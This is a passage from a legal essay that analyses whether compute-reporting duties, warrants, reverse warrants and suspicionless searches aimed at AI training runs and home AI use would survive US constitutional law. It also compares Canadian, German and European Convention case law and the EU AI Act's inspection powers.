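Some reports lie between a count and an opinion. Suppose a customer used 40 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's GB300. At 20% of the chip's peak rate, the run would come to:

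40,000,000 × 3,600 × 2.25×10^15 × 0.2 ≈ 6.5×10^25 operations.

At 40% of peak, the total would be 1.3×10^26 operations, which is over the American threshold. A provider can measure chip-hours directly, but to report operations it may have to estimate how efficiently somebody else's program ran. That estimate still concerns a fact, and a law could make the reporting duty safer from a free speech challenge by prescribing the formula, whereas no formula exists for deciding whether a use is "dangerous".

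Recent rulings on technology companies support the distinction between facts and judgements. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories of content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that the state could require companies to disclose their existing policies, but not to describe those policies in the state's terms on politically contentious subjects. The same court blocked another California law that made online services assess the risks their products posed to children, because it required them to give opinions on what was harmful. Companies would have had to give those assessments only to the state attorney general, on request, so confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting law from a free speech challenge.

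The first test of an AI disclosure law is the suit by Elon Musk's company xAI over California's Assembly Bill 2013. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the law's main requirement, a "high-level summary" of the data that developers used to train a publicly available system. In March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare products. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the *Zauderer* test, which he said the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. He also said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end. xAI has appealed, and *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), a brief filed in that appeal in July, urges the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency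 Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the suit also claims the law takes trade secrets.

Bernal's reasoning does not settle the case of a company that trains a model in its own building and sells nothing. A report on that training run would not help any customer choose a product, so it might not be commercial speech. If it is not, strict scrutiny would apply in theory, and Lu's conclusion about cloud providers would not extend to the company.

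I doubt that a court would go that far.

The Eighth Circuit rejected a similar claim in *United States v. Sindel* (1995), in which a lawyer had left his clients' names off the tax form for reporting cash payments above $10,000. The judges reasoned that he had to give the government information, not spread a message he disagreed with. A form for reporting the date, place and total compute of a training run looks much more like that tax form than like an essay on the harms of a product.

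California's and New York's AI laws include both kinds of duty. New York's disclosure statement, which names a developer's owners and contacts, should be easy to defend. California's summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to challenge because they require opinions, though the state can argue that each developer gives its own opinion in its own words. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts, tie them to a product where possible, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed question.

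A duty on individuals to report how they use AI at home would be much harder to defend than any of these. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people return a card to the post office before it would deliver foreign "communist political propaganda". The law did not ban this material, but many people would not want their names on a list of those who asked for it. A register of everyone who runs an uncensored chatbot on a home computer would discourage lawful reading in the same way. A register that recorded only the number of chips a person owned would disclose far less.

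### Orders to write decryption software

A government that wanted more than usage figures might order cloud providers to build a way into their customers' encrypted data. The closest precedent is Apple's dispute with the FBI, which ended without a ruling on free speech. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone one of the attackers had used. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the phone's limits on guessing the passcode. Apple asked the judge to withdraw the order, arguing among other things that it could not be forced to write code it objected to. The FBI then got into the phone with outside help and dropped its demand.

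Lu argues that ordering cloud providers to break their encryption would be compelled speech. Amazon, Microsoft and Google advertise that customers can keep data where even the provider cannot read it, so in her view their encryption software expresses a position on privacy as well as protecting data. Breaking it would force them to contradict that position. She would apply strict scrutiny and expects a general mandate to fail, because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous models, whose developers could add their own encryption anyway.

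The second half of this argument is stronger than the first, since a general mandate would be very broad. It is doubtful that a decryption tool carries a message, because only a machine would read it, and a provider could tell its customers publicly that it had built the tool under protest. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court held that law schools did not endorse the military's policies by admitting its recruiters, and treated the emails they had to send on the recruiters' behalf as incidental. Since 1994, Congress has also required telephone companies to design their networks so that officials with a court order can tap them, and that law still stands. *Defense Distributed*, which the Third Circuit decided after Lu wrote, further weakens her position, because a decryption tool is almost purely functional code.

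Providers would do better to rely on their customers' Fourth Amendment claims, or on the lack of a statute authorising the order. In another iPhone case in February 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government a similar order because he found that the old law it relied on did not authorise one. Congress could fill that gap for AI, but it has passed no law requiring cloud providers to decrypt training jobs.

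The same reasoning would apply if Congress required NVIDIA to write firmware that counts a chip's operations. NVIDIA could argue that the firmware is compelled speech, but the code would only count operations, and the report would contain only the total. NVIDIA would have a stronger objection if it had to sign a statement that a customer's computing was safe.

### Right-to-compute laws

Some states have begun to protect private computing by statute. Montana was the first, with the Right to Compute Act, signed by Governor Greg Gianforte in April 2025. The act describes restrictions on owning or using computing resources as infringements of the rights to property and free expression. It lets state and local governments restrict private ownership or use of these resources for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.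 This test is roughly strict scrutiny, and it applies whether or not a court would consider the computing a form of speech.

The act lists some interests that count as compelling, including dealing with fraud, protecting people from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes, and abating nuisances that data centres cause. It also requires operators who put AI in control of critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own versions in 2025, New Hampshire's as an amendment to the state constitution.

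Such a law would make it difficult for a Montana agency to cap the size of training runs. It might not stop the agency from requiring reports, because a company that files a form can still use its computers as it likes. The words "for lawful purposes" also weaken the protection. If the state made a particular use of AI a crime, defenders of the ban would argue that the use was no longer lawful, so the act did not apply. A court could avoid that circular result by testing the criminal law against the act, but a later legislature could still write an exception, because one legislature's statute cannot bind the next. New Hampshire's proposed form would be more durable for that reason.

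No state can impose these limits on federal agencies. Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Montana could not exempt its residents from a federal reporting rule or turn away FBI agents with a federal warrant. It could, however, refuse to help them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. A state could likewise keep its police out of a federal programme to search for AI hardware, and federal agents would have to do the searches themselves.

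## When would a warrant, or an exception to the warrant rule, allow detection?

Police normally need a warrant to search a computer for evidence of a crime. Training a model is not a federal crime, so a warrant to search a company's computers for evidence of training would first require a new offence, such as training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence.

### Evidence against a particular person

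*Illinois v. Gates* (1983) shows how little evidence police may need for a warrant. An anonymous letter told police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, that Susan and Lance Gates dealt in drugs. The letter said she would drive their car to Florida, and he would fly down and drive it back loaded with drugs. Agents then watched Lance fly to Florida, go to a motel room registered to his wife, and drive north the next morning. None of this was illegal, and the letter alone would not have been enough. The Supreme Court found probable cause because the details police had confirmed made the rest of the letter believable.

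In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court explained that a magistrate must find a fair probability of two things: that the place holds the materials police want, and that those materials would help to catch or convict a criminal. Records showing that a company bought 32,000 chips do much to establish the first but little to establish the second, because owning chips is lawful.

A licensing law would make the second much easier to show. If a site ran one very large training job for three months and the regulator's register listed no licence for it, investigators would already have evidence of most of the offence. If the law instead made it a crime to build a "dangerous" model, the same usage figures would prove little.

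A tip from an engineer who had read the run's logs would be strong evidence, but an anonymous tip would be weak until police had confirmed some of it. They could check, for example, that the site's power demand rose on the date the tipster gave.

A leaked copy of the model would also help. Engineers estimate the operations in a training run as roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights the model uses to process each token and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The leaked file reveals N. If N is one trillion, the run passed the limit once D exceeded:

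10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13, or about 17 trillion tokens.

The file does not reveal D, so investigators would need a witness or an expert's estimate based on how well the model performs.

The AI output a home user shares is usually the only lead police have, as it was in Steven Anderegg's case. If the user never shares the pictures, police must wait for a tip from someone who has seen the screen or the disk.

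### What the warrant would describe

Once investigators have probable cause, the warrant must still limit the search. It can be addressed to a cloud provider that has done nothing wrong, because *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) allows police to search an innocent party's premises for evidence against somebody else. For the company in its own building, a sufficiently specific warrant might name the offence and the address, cover only the three months of the suspected run, and authorise officers to copy:

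- scheduling and power logs that show which chips worked together, and for how long;
- settings files and training logs that state the model's size, the amount of data and the number of operations;
- saved copies of the weights, as far as officers need them to show that the work was one continuous run;
- messages in which staff ordered the run or discussed the missing licence.

The warrant should leave out other customers' files, unrelated models and the text of the training data. If officers later had reason to read that text, they could go back to the magistrate. These limits have to appear in the warrant itself. In *Groh v. Ramirez* (2004), a federal agent listed the weapons he was looking for in his application but not in the warrant, and the Supreme Court held the search of the family's ranch unlawful.

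Computers make such limits hard to keep, because officers often have to look through a whole disk to find the few files they may seize. *Making Warrants Great Again* (2026), by ACLU lawyer Jennifer Granick, discusses how to keep searches under warrants for electronic data from becoming general searches. A magistrate could ask a separate team to sort the files and give investigators only those the warrant covers.

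A warrant for the home user should similarly specify the images, the prompts that produced them and any messages that sent them to others. A warrant for "all evidence of AI use" would be far too broad, since nearly everything a person does with AI is legal.

*Karo* offers a model for a warrant to monitor a machine when police don't yet know where it is. The Court said that agents could describe the object that would carry a beeper, why they wanted to track the beeper, and how long they needed to do so. A warrant to read one suspect chip's usage reports for 30 days could follow the same pattern.

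### Warrants that start with no suspect

Sometimes police know of a crime but have no suspect, so they order a company to search everyone's records for people who match the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that investigators call these reverse warrants because they work backwards from evidence to a person. Google received its first geofence warrant, a type of reverse warrant, in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

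A reverse warrant for AI would order a cloud provider to name every customer who used more than, for example, 10,000 chips last month. The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect names and chip-hours alone, so the dispute over reverse warrants matters more when officials want data with stronger protection, such as the names of everyone who gave a chatbot a particular prompt.

In *United States v. Smith*, the Fifth Circuit (2024) held that no geofence warrant can be lawful. Postal inspectors investigating a robbery in Mississippi had asked Google to identify phones near the post office during a one-hour period. To find them, Google had to check all 592 million accounts that used Location History. The court rejected the government's argument that the warrant was narrow because it sought data about one crime at one place and time. It reasoned that the search was broad even if the results were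 narrow, and that the warrant described no suspect. The court still upheld the convictions because the inspectors had used a new technique in good faith.

The judges also borrowed an example from the law professor Stephen Henderson. A prosecutor who is sure that some customer of a bank is cheating on taxes cannot, on that ground, read every customer's records. If she could, police would always prefer a larger database, because a larger one is more likely to contain a criminal. Suppose one cloud customer in 10,000 is breaking the law. The chance that a list of *n* customers includes at least one offender is:

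1 − 0.9999^*n*

The chance that a group includes at least one offender is 1% for 100 customers, 63% for 10,000 and over 99% for 50,000, but the chance that any particular customer is an offender stays at 0.01%. Henderson therefore wants probable cause for each person whose records police obtain.

Orin Kerr called the decision "astonishing" in *The Fifth Circuit Shuts Down Geofence Warrants* (2024). In a later article, Kerr (2026) argued that the extent of a search depends on what it reveals to people, directly or by implication, regardless of how much data a program scans along the way. He told the Supreme Court in his *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) that a geofence warrant is specific enough if it sets tight limits on time and place. He thought the first step of the *Chatrie* warrant met that standard but was unsure about the second, in which officers chose which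 people to track outside the geofence.

Under Kerr's approach, the size of the threshold would matter a great deal. A list of customers who used more than 10,000 chips would expose a few large firms and show only that everyone else had used fewer, while a list of those who used more than ten would expose thousands of ordinary businesses.

Kerr is more convincing about the size of the database. A provider may also run a program over every account to look up one named customer, and nobody calls that a general search. But his argument does not rebut Henderson's. Heavy use of chips is not itself suspicious, so most people on the list would be there without any evidence against them.

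State courts have split over warrants to identify people who searched for a particular term. After a fatal house fire in Colorado, police had Google identify devices that had searched for the address in the previous two weeks, which led to five internet addresses. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court held that obtaining this information was a search under the state constitution, but found the warrant specific enough because the search term filtered out nearly everyone. It left open whether police needed probable cause for each user, and allowed the evidence because police had acted in good faith. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, a Pennsylvania rape case, the main opinion concluded that ordinary users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their searches. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is uncertain how *Chatrie* applies to police searches of this kind.

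In October the Fourth Circuit scheduled argument in the remanded *Chatrie* case, in which it must decide whether the warrant was valid (Mealey's, *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case*, 2026). The Supreme Court has told the Eleventh Circuit and Texas's highest criminal court to reconsider geofence rulings (Mealey's, *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings*, 2026).

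Other courts are dealing with "tower dumps", in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to certain antennas. Techdirt's *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional* (2026) describes the latest refusal to allow one in Mississippi, where *Smith* is binding. In November the ACLU and EFF asked the Ninth Circuit to forbid every reverse location warrant, according to Crocker's *We’re Asking the Ninth Circuit to Hold Reverse Location Warrants Categorically Unconstitutional* (2026). In its *Amicus Brief in Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, agreed that geofencing is a search but urged the Supreme Court to avoid an all-or-nothing ruling and leave room for legislation.

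For AI, the result would depend largely on whether police already knew of a crime. The officers in *Chatrie* were investigating a known robbery. A request to identify last month's heavy chip users would begin without a known offence, so it would probably fail even under Kerr's approach.

A better warrant would start from an illegal model that had already been found. Experts might estimate that its developer used 60 to 90 million chip-hours and finished it in spring. Investigators could then ask each large provider how many accounts fit that estimate, without names, and return to the magistrate before learning who held the accounts. That would meet Justice Jackson's main complaint about the *Chatrie* warrant, which let officers narrow the list without supervision. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* recommends that Congress require a judge's approval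 at every stage, limit reverse searches to serious felonies, and make police delete unlawfully collected data. The warrant would still be invalid in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi if a court there treated usage logs like phone locations.

### Emergencies

Police may search without a warrant if they reasonably believe that they must act at once to protect life, catch a fleeing suspect or stop someone from destroying evidence. In *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), officers in Utah looked through a window, saw a fight in which one man was spitting blood, and went in. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the entry. In *Chatrie*, the Court kept this exception and added that it could justify a geofence search.

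Police can search without a warrant in an emergency, but only as far as the emergency requires. In *Mincey v. Arizona* (1978), police spent four days searching an apartment where a drug suspect had killed an officer, and took more than 200 objects. The Court held that they needed a warrant because nobody was still in danger and the seriousness of the crime did not by itself create an emergency.

If a chatbot company told police that a customer planned to release a toxin that evening, officers could lawfully get the customer's name and location without waiting for a warrant. A three-month training run leaves time to seek one, because officers can reach a magistrate by phone within hours.

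If officers fear that a company will delete its logs, they can secure the scene while someone gets a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Court allowed police to keep a man out of his trailer for about two hours so that he could not destroy his marijuana. Officers with probable cause could similarly cut a server room's network connection for a few hours, although this might harm a business with many customers far more than the wait harmed McArthur.

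### Needs beyond ordinary policing

Courts also allow some searches without individual suspicion when the government has a "special need" beyond ordinary law enforcement. If the programme's main purpose is not to find evidence of ordinary crime, the court weighs the importance of the need and the programme's effectiveness against the intrusion. The Supreme Court upheld the railway drug tests in *Skinner* on this basis.

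*Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990) concerned a police roadblock to catch drunk drivers. In about 75 minutes, officers stopped 126 vehicles for an average of 25 seconds each and arrested two drivers. The Supreme Court upheld the programme because drunk driving endangers everyone on the road and the stops were brief.

After bombers attacked London's transport system in July 2005, New York police began checking bags at subway entrances. The Second Circuit upheld the searches in *MacWade v. Kelly* (2006), although police knew of no specific threat against the city's subway. Officers chose passengers by a fixed rule, such as every tenth person, and looked only in containers large enough to hold a bomb. They could not read private papers, and anyone who refused could leave the station.

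Indianapolis tried the same approach against drugs. Between August and November 1998, its police stopped 1,161 vehicles at six checkpoints and led a dog around each vehicle. They made 55 arrests for drugs and 49 for other offences, a much higher rate than in *Sitz*. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck the programme down, six to three, because its primary purpose was to find evidence of ordinary crime. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that if that purpose were enough, such roadblocks could become a routine part of American life. She added that the Fourth Amendment would almost certainly allow a suitably limited roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, or to catch a dangerous criminal likely to flee by a particular road.

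A good long-term aim does not exempt a programme from the warrant rule if it works by threatening arrest. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave positive results to the police, hoping the threat of arrest would push the women into treatment. The Court held that the tests were unlawful without the patients' consent because their immediate purpose was to gather evidence for law enforcement.

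A safety agency would have a fair claim to the special needs exception if it checked large clusters for signs of a dangerous model, shut down unsafe runs and kept its findings from prosecutors. A programme that scanned home computers for illegal images and sent the owners' names to the police would be searching homes for evidence of ordinary crime, a purpose that *Edmond* held could not justify suspicionless vehicle checkpoints.

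### Security threats inside the country

Officials might argue that they were gathering intelligence and did not intend to prosecute anyone. The Supreme Court considered that argument in a 1972 case usually called *Keith*, after the trial judge, Damon Keith. Prosecutors had charged three men with conspiracy and one of them, Lawrence Plamondon, with bombing a CIA office in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The government had overheard Plamondon on a wiretap that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant.

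The government argued that security surveillance was an ongoing effort to understand threats, that judges lacked the expertise to assess it, and that applying to a court would cause leaks. It also pointed to 1,562 bombings in the United States in the first half of 1971. No justice found the wiretap lawful. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the Court that judges regularly handle difficult and secret matters, and that people who merely dissent from government policy are the most likely targets of unchecked surveillance.

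*Keith* would apply directly to warrantless interception of an American group's prompts, even if officials sincerely believed the group was designing a weapon. But Powell suggested that Congress could create a more flexible warrant procedure for domestic security, with a different standard of probable cause. Congress has not done so for purely domestic groups. It could try to create such a procedure for AI, provided a judge still approved the surveillance beforehand.

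### Foreign intelligence

*Keith* did not decide what rules apply to foreign powers and their agents. Congress set some of those rules in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, the government must generally persuade a special court that the target is probably a foreign power or its agent. The government does not have to show that a crime is likely, unless the target is an American whose alleged role as an agent depends on criminal conduct.

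Section 702, which Congress added in 2008 and has had to renew periodically, needs no individual court orders. Once the special court approves general procedures, the government can require American companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. In 2024 Congress extended the law to many companies that merely have access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which may include data centres. It exempted homes, hotels and restaurants.

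This would help officials watch a foreign laboratory that rented chips in Virginia and controlled them from overseas, because its staff's messages would pass through an American company. It is less certain that officials could collect the training job itself, since data moving between chips may not count as a communication. Officials are not allowed to target an American company this way, or to target a foreigner as a pretext for watching an American.

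The collection still includes messages that Americans send to a target. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit found this incidental collection reasonable, but held that searching the stored data for an American's name is a separate act that needs its own justification. So an agency that collected a foreign developer's messages could not assume it was free to look up every American who had used the developer's model.

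### Danger as a reason to watch everyone

Officials might argue that because AI could help someone make a weapon that kills millions, the government must monitor all computing all the time. The cases give this argument some support. O'Connor's remark in *Edmond* shows that the scale and urgency of a threat can justify stopping people without suspicion, and the New York subway case shows that police need not wait for a specific plot.

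In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Court held that an anonymous tip about a man with a gun did not justify frisking him. But it left open whether a tip about a bomb would need to be as reliable. A court might thus accept weaker evidence for a search for an AI-designed pathogen than for a search for an unlicensed training run.

None of these cases supports monitoring without an end date. O'Connor was describing a roadblock tailored to an imminent attack. A driver in *Sitz* lost 25 seconds, and a subway passenger could refuse the search and leave, but the owner of a monitored computer would have no comparable way to refuse. The Court also wants evidence that a danger is real. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), it struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates, partly because the state had not shown a drug problem among its officials.

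Effectiveness is another weakness. No home computer could complete a large training run, so the more serious danger is that its owner runs a powerful model that somebody else trained. To detect that, the government would have to read the owner's questions and the model's answers, which are the most private information on the machine.

Supporters could fairly reply that requiring an imminent threat may leave too little time, since a stolen model can spread in minutes. That is a good reason to act early at the few places that hold the largest models and clusters, where licences and inspections can work, but a much weaker reason to monitor everyone. Bombs can also go off without warning, and the justices in *Keith* required a judge's approval even after more than 1,500 bombings in six months.

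If intelligence agencies learned that terrorists planned to run a particular stolen model on rented chips within two days, a court would probably uphold a government order requiring every large provider to search immediately for files matching the model's hash. O'Connor would have upheld the roadblock on similar grounds. The court would probably not let the government continue the scan after the threat had passed, or extend it to abuse images and send the matches to the police.

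## How do courts outside the United States answer the question?

Canadian courts also begin by asking whether police carried out a search, but they weigh the state's interest in law enforcement as part of that question. European courts usually accept that monitoring interferes with a right, and then ask whether the government has justified the interference. These methods can lead to the opposite of the American result on nearly identical facts.

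### Heat and electricity in Canada

In 1999 an untested informant told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police that Walter Tessling and another man were producing marijuana. The power company reported normal electricity use, and officers who watched the buildings saw nothing suspicious. Police then flew a thermal camera over Tessling's house in Kingsville, Ontario, without a warrant. They used the image and the statements of two informants to get a search warrant, and found marijuana and several guns.

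In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), all seven Supreme Court of Canada judges who took part agreed that flying over a home with a heat-sensing camera was not a search. Section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects people against "unreasonable search or seizure", much as the Fourth Amendment does. But Justice Ian Binnie declined to follow *Kyllo*'s rule that every detail of a home is intimate, and instead considered what police could learn from the image. The camera could not distinguish the heat of a sauna from that of a pottery kiln or a grow lamp, so it revealed nothing about Tessling's "biographical core", meaning the intimate details of his lifestyle and choices.

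Binnie accepted that police could therefore take heat pictures of any home whenever they liked. But he said that a heat picture alone could never justify a warrant, and that courts should judge each technology by what it can do at the time, so better cameras might lead to a different answer. He also addressed the circularity problem in the *Katz* test. A person who fears that their phone is tapped does not lose protection by expecting less privacy, because the standard is what people ought to be able to expect.

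Under *Tessling*, Canadian police could drive a thermal camera through a city to look for hot houses, which *Kyllo* forbids, but they could not search a house merely because it was warm. *Tessling* would not cover a sensor that recovered the images a home computer was generating.

The court was less united about electricity. Calgary police suspected Daniel Gomboc of growing marijuana after they noticed condensation on his windows and no snow on his roof. At their request, the utility attached a digital recording ammeter, which logs the current flowing into a house over time. The readings showed a cycle of about 18 hours, one of the patterns that Sacramento's utility later looked for. Police got a warrant and found more than 165 kilograms of marijuana.

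In *R. v. Gomboc (D.J.)* (2010), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the conviction by seven votes to two, but no opinion had a majority. Four judges thought the device revealed only how much electricity the house consumed. Three others, led by Justice Rosalie Abella, considered information about activity inside a home presumptively private. According to the official summary reproduced in *Supreme Court considers privacy in electricity consumption* (2010), they said the case might well have been decided differently without an Alberta regulation that let customers ask the utility to keep their data confidential, which Gomboc had not done. The two dissenters replied that ordinary customers could hardly know about an obscure regulation.

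Five of the nine judges therefore thought a detailed record of a home's power use could deserve protection. In a province without such a regulation, police who asked a utility to record the power use of a suspected home AI server would have a weak legal position. Abella's reasoning also supports protecting households that can't opt out, such as those in *Naperville*, because she relied on Gomboc's ability to refuse disclosure.

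### Internet addresses in Canada

In 2017, Calgary police investigating fraudulent online purchases from a liquor store asked Moneris, which processed the store's payments, for the buyer's IP addresses. Moneris volunteered two. Police then got a court order requiring the internet provider to name the customers behind them, who were Andrei Bykovets and his father. Canadian police have needed judicial authorisation to get those names since a 2014 ruling, *R. v. Spencer*. Bykovets argued that they had also needed it to get the IP addresses from Moneris.

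The Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four for the accused in *R. v. Bykovets* (2024). Justice Andromache Karakatsanis held that a police request for an internet address is a search, because the address links a person to everything they do online from that connection. This was so even though police wanted the address only to apply for another court order. She also rejected the American third-party doctrine and repeated an earlier statement that Canadians need not become "digital recluses" to keep some privacy. Justice Suzanne Côté wrote for the dissenters that an address by itself reveals only which company provides someone's internet service.

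The majority's reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Tessling*. Binnie relied on the fact that a thermal image means nothing by itself, while Karakatsanis refused to consider only what an IP address reveals by itself. She cited *Tessling* without overruling it, so police may still take thermal images, but the court has moved towards protecting facts that become revealing in combination. *Rethinking the Applicability of Section 8 of the Canadian Charter*, a preprint, argues that the court's recent digital rulings have implicitly cast doubt on the principle that used to limit the right.

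Canadian officials would need a judge's approval to get a cloud provider's record of the internet addresses that had logged in to a suspicious account, whereas American officials would need only a subpoena. It is harder to say whether Canadian officials would need approval to get a customer's chip-hours. The customer could still claim privacy in the figures even though the provider holds them, but a company's total computing use reveals little about anybody's lifestyle. Canadian courts have also long allowed regulators, such as tax officials, to demand business records under looser rules than those for the police.

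Canada's Parliament may soon give investigators more data to request. Bill C-22, which the government introduced in March 2026, would require a court order for most subscriber information, according to Fasken's *The Government of Canada Introduces Bill C-22* (2026), a law firm's summary of the original text. It would also make providers retain metadata, meaning records about communications but not their contents. The law professor Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that a Senate committee added a requirement that the bill's powers be necessary and proportionate, but refused to limit retention to data that providers already collect. The Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December and returned it to the House of Commons.

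### Germany's right to a trustworthy computer

In 2006 the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia passed a law allowing its domestic intelligence agency to secretly break into computers. A journalist, a member of the Left party and several lawyers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down on 27 February 2008.

The court found a gap in the existing rights. The secrecy of telecommunications protects messages while they travel, but not files on a disk. The inviolability of the home doesn't protect someone whose laptop an agency hacks remotely, wherever the laptop is. The court therefore derived a new right, to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems, from the general right of personality. It covers systems that may hold enough personal data to reveal large parts of someone's life. An agency violates a system's integrity when it gains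 control of the machine, even before it copies anything.

The court set these conditions for secret access:

1. A statute must authorise the access clearly.
2. Specific facts must indicate a danger to an interest of paramount importance. These interests are life, bodily safety, personal liberty, and public goods on which the state's existence or the basis of human life depends.
3. The danger need not be about to materialise, but the facts must point to particular people as its source.
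4. A judge must ordinarily approve the access beforehand.
5. The law must protect the most private part of life, for example by requiring officials to delete intimate material.

A plan to use a model on a home computer to make a pathogen could meet this test. Training a model above a size limit would not meet it unless officials had facts showing that the particular developer was endangering lives. In criminal investigations, German law allows hidden searches only on suspicion of a particularly serious offence, whereas the Fourth Amendment does not limit the most intrusive methods by the gravity of the crime.

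In 2008 the court also held that measuring the electromagnetic radiation of a computer in a home to monitor its use intrudes on the home, even if the computer works offline. American courts would probably reach the same result under *Kyllo*. In 2016 the German court extended the protection of computer systems to data that people store on outside servers and legitimately expect to stay confidential. A person who kept private files with a cloud provider would benefit. A company's training cluster fits less well because the right protects personality, so the company would have to rely mainly on its rights in its premises and business.

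The court applied these principles to police spyware in two decisions of 24 June 2025. In one, it upheld a North Rhine-Westphalia police law that allowed officers to install software on a device to read messages before encryption, because the law confined this to preventing terrorism and similarly grave crimes. In the other, it struck down part of the federal criminal procedure code that allowed the same technique for offences with a maximum sentence of three years or less. It also found the federal provision for searching a whole device formally defective, because parliament had not named one of the rights it was restricting. The court left that provision in force until parliament replaces it.

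### The European Convention on Human Rights

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence in 46 countries, including Germany and the United Kingdom. When a government interferes with any of these, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies three tests:

- The interference must have a basis in law that people can find and understand, with safeguards against abuse.
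- It must pursue a legitimate aim, such as national security or the prevention of crime.
- It must be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a pressing need and is proportionate.

Governments seldom lose on the second test. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the government lost on the first. Swiss police had found an internet address that someone was using to share child abuse images, and Slovenian police got the subscriber's name from the internet provider without a court order. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because Slovenian law was unclear and gave too little protection against arbitrary requests. It treated the subscriber's identity as private even though the user had exposed the address to strangers and the crime was serious.

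However, a clear law can impose broad registration requirements. In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), two activists objected to a German law that made everyone who bought a prepaid phone card register a name, address and date of birth. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that registration interfered with private life but found it proportionate, because the data were limited and the law controlled who could use them. A register of the owners of large AI clusters would be even easier to defend. A register of every graphics card would reach many more people, but *Breyer* suggests that it would not fail merely because the people on it were not under suspicion.

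Article 8 protects companies too. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992) the court applied it to a lawyer's office, which police had searched to identify the author of an insulting letter to a judge. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002) it found a violation where competition inspectors had raided construction firms and seized thousands of documents without a judge's approval.

*Bernh Larsen Holding AS v. Norway* (2013), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, is the closest precedent for an AI audit. Norwegian tax officials demanded a copy of everything on a server that several companies shared. The companies objected that the copy would include other firms' data and employees' private messages. The court held by five votes to two that the demand was lawful, although no judge had approved it in advance, because there were other safeguards. The companies had received notice and could be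 present, the officials sealed the backup copy while the companies appealed, and the law required the officials to destroy the copy after the audit. By this reasoning, a European regulator could copy a company's training logs without a warrant if it had similar safeguards.

In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) the European Court of Human Rights set a firmer limit on government access to encrypted messages. Russia's security service had ordered the messaging company Telegram to help decode the messages of six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram said it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening security for everyone who used them. Anton Podchasov, another user, challenged the order. The court held unanimously that a duty to decrypt such messages was disproportionate because it might force providers to weaken encryption for all users. Podchasov did not have to prove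 that anyone had read his messages, a lower bar for challengers than *Clapper* sets in the United States.

A law that required cloud providers to break confidential computing for every customer would face the same objection, though the court's reasoning concerned private messages, and a company's training data might weigh less. Russia left the Convention in 2022, so the ruling matters mainly to other governments. Canada does not belong to the Convention. Geist (2026) reports in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that Canadian senators voted 49 to 13 in December against an amendment to Bill C-22 that would have stopped officials from using one part of the bill to compel providers to decrypt data or weaken encryption.

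### What the European Commission may demand

In the European Union, the European Commission can already inspect some AI models under the AI Act. Article 91 lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts. Article 93 lets it require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

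Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them for refusing access or giving misleading information, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine. No judge reviews a demand for access or information before the provider must answer it, so an American version might need to add the precompliance review that *Patel* requires.

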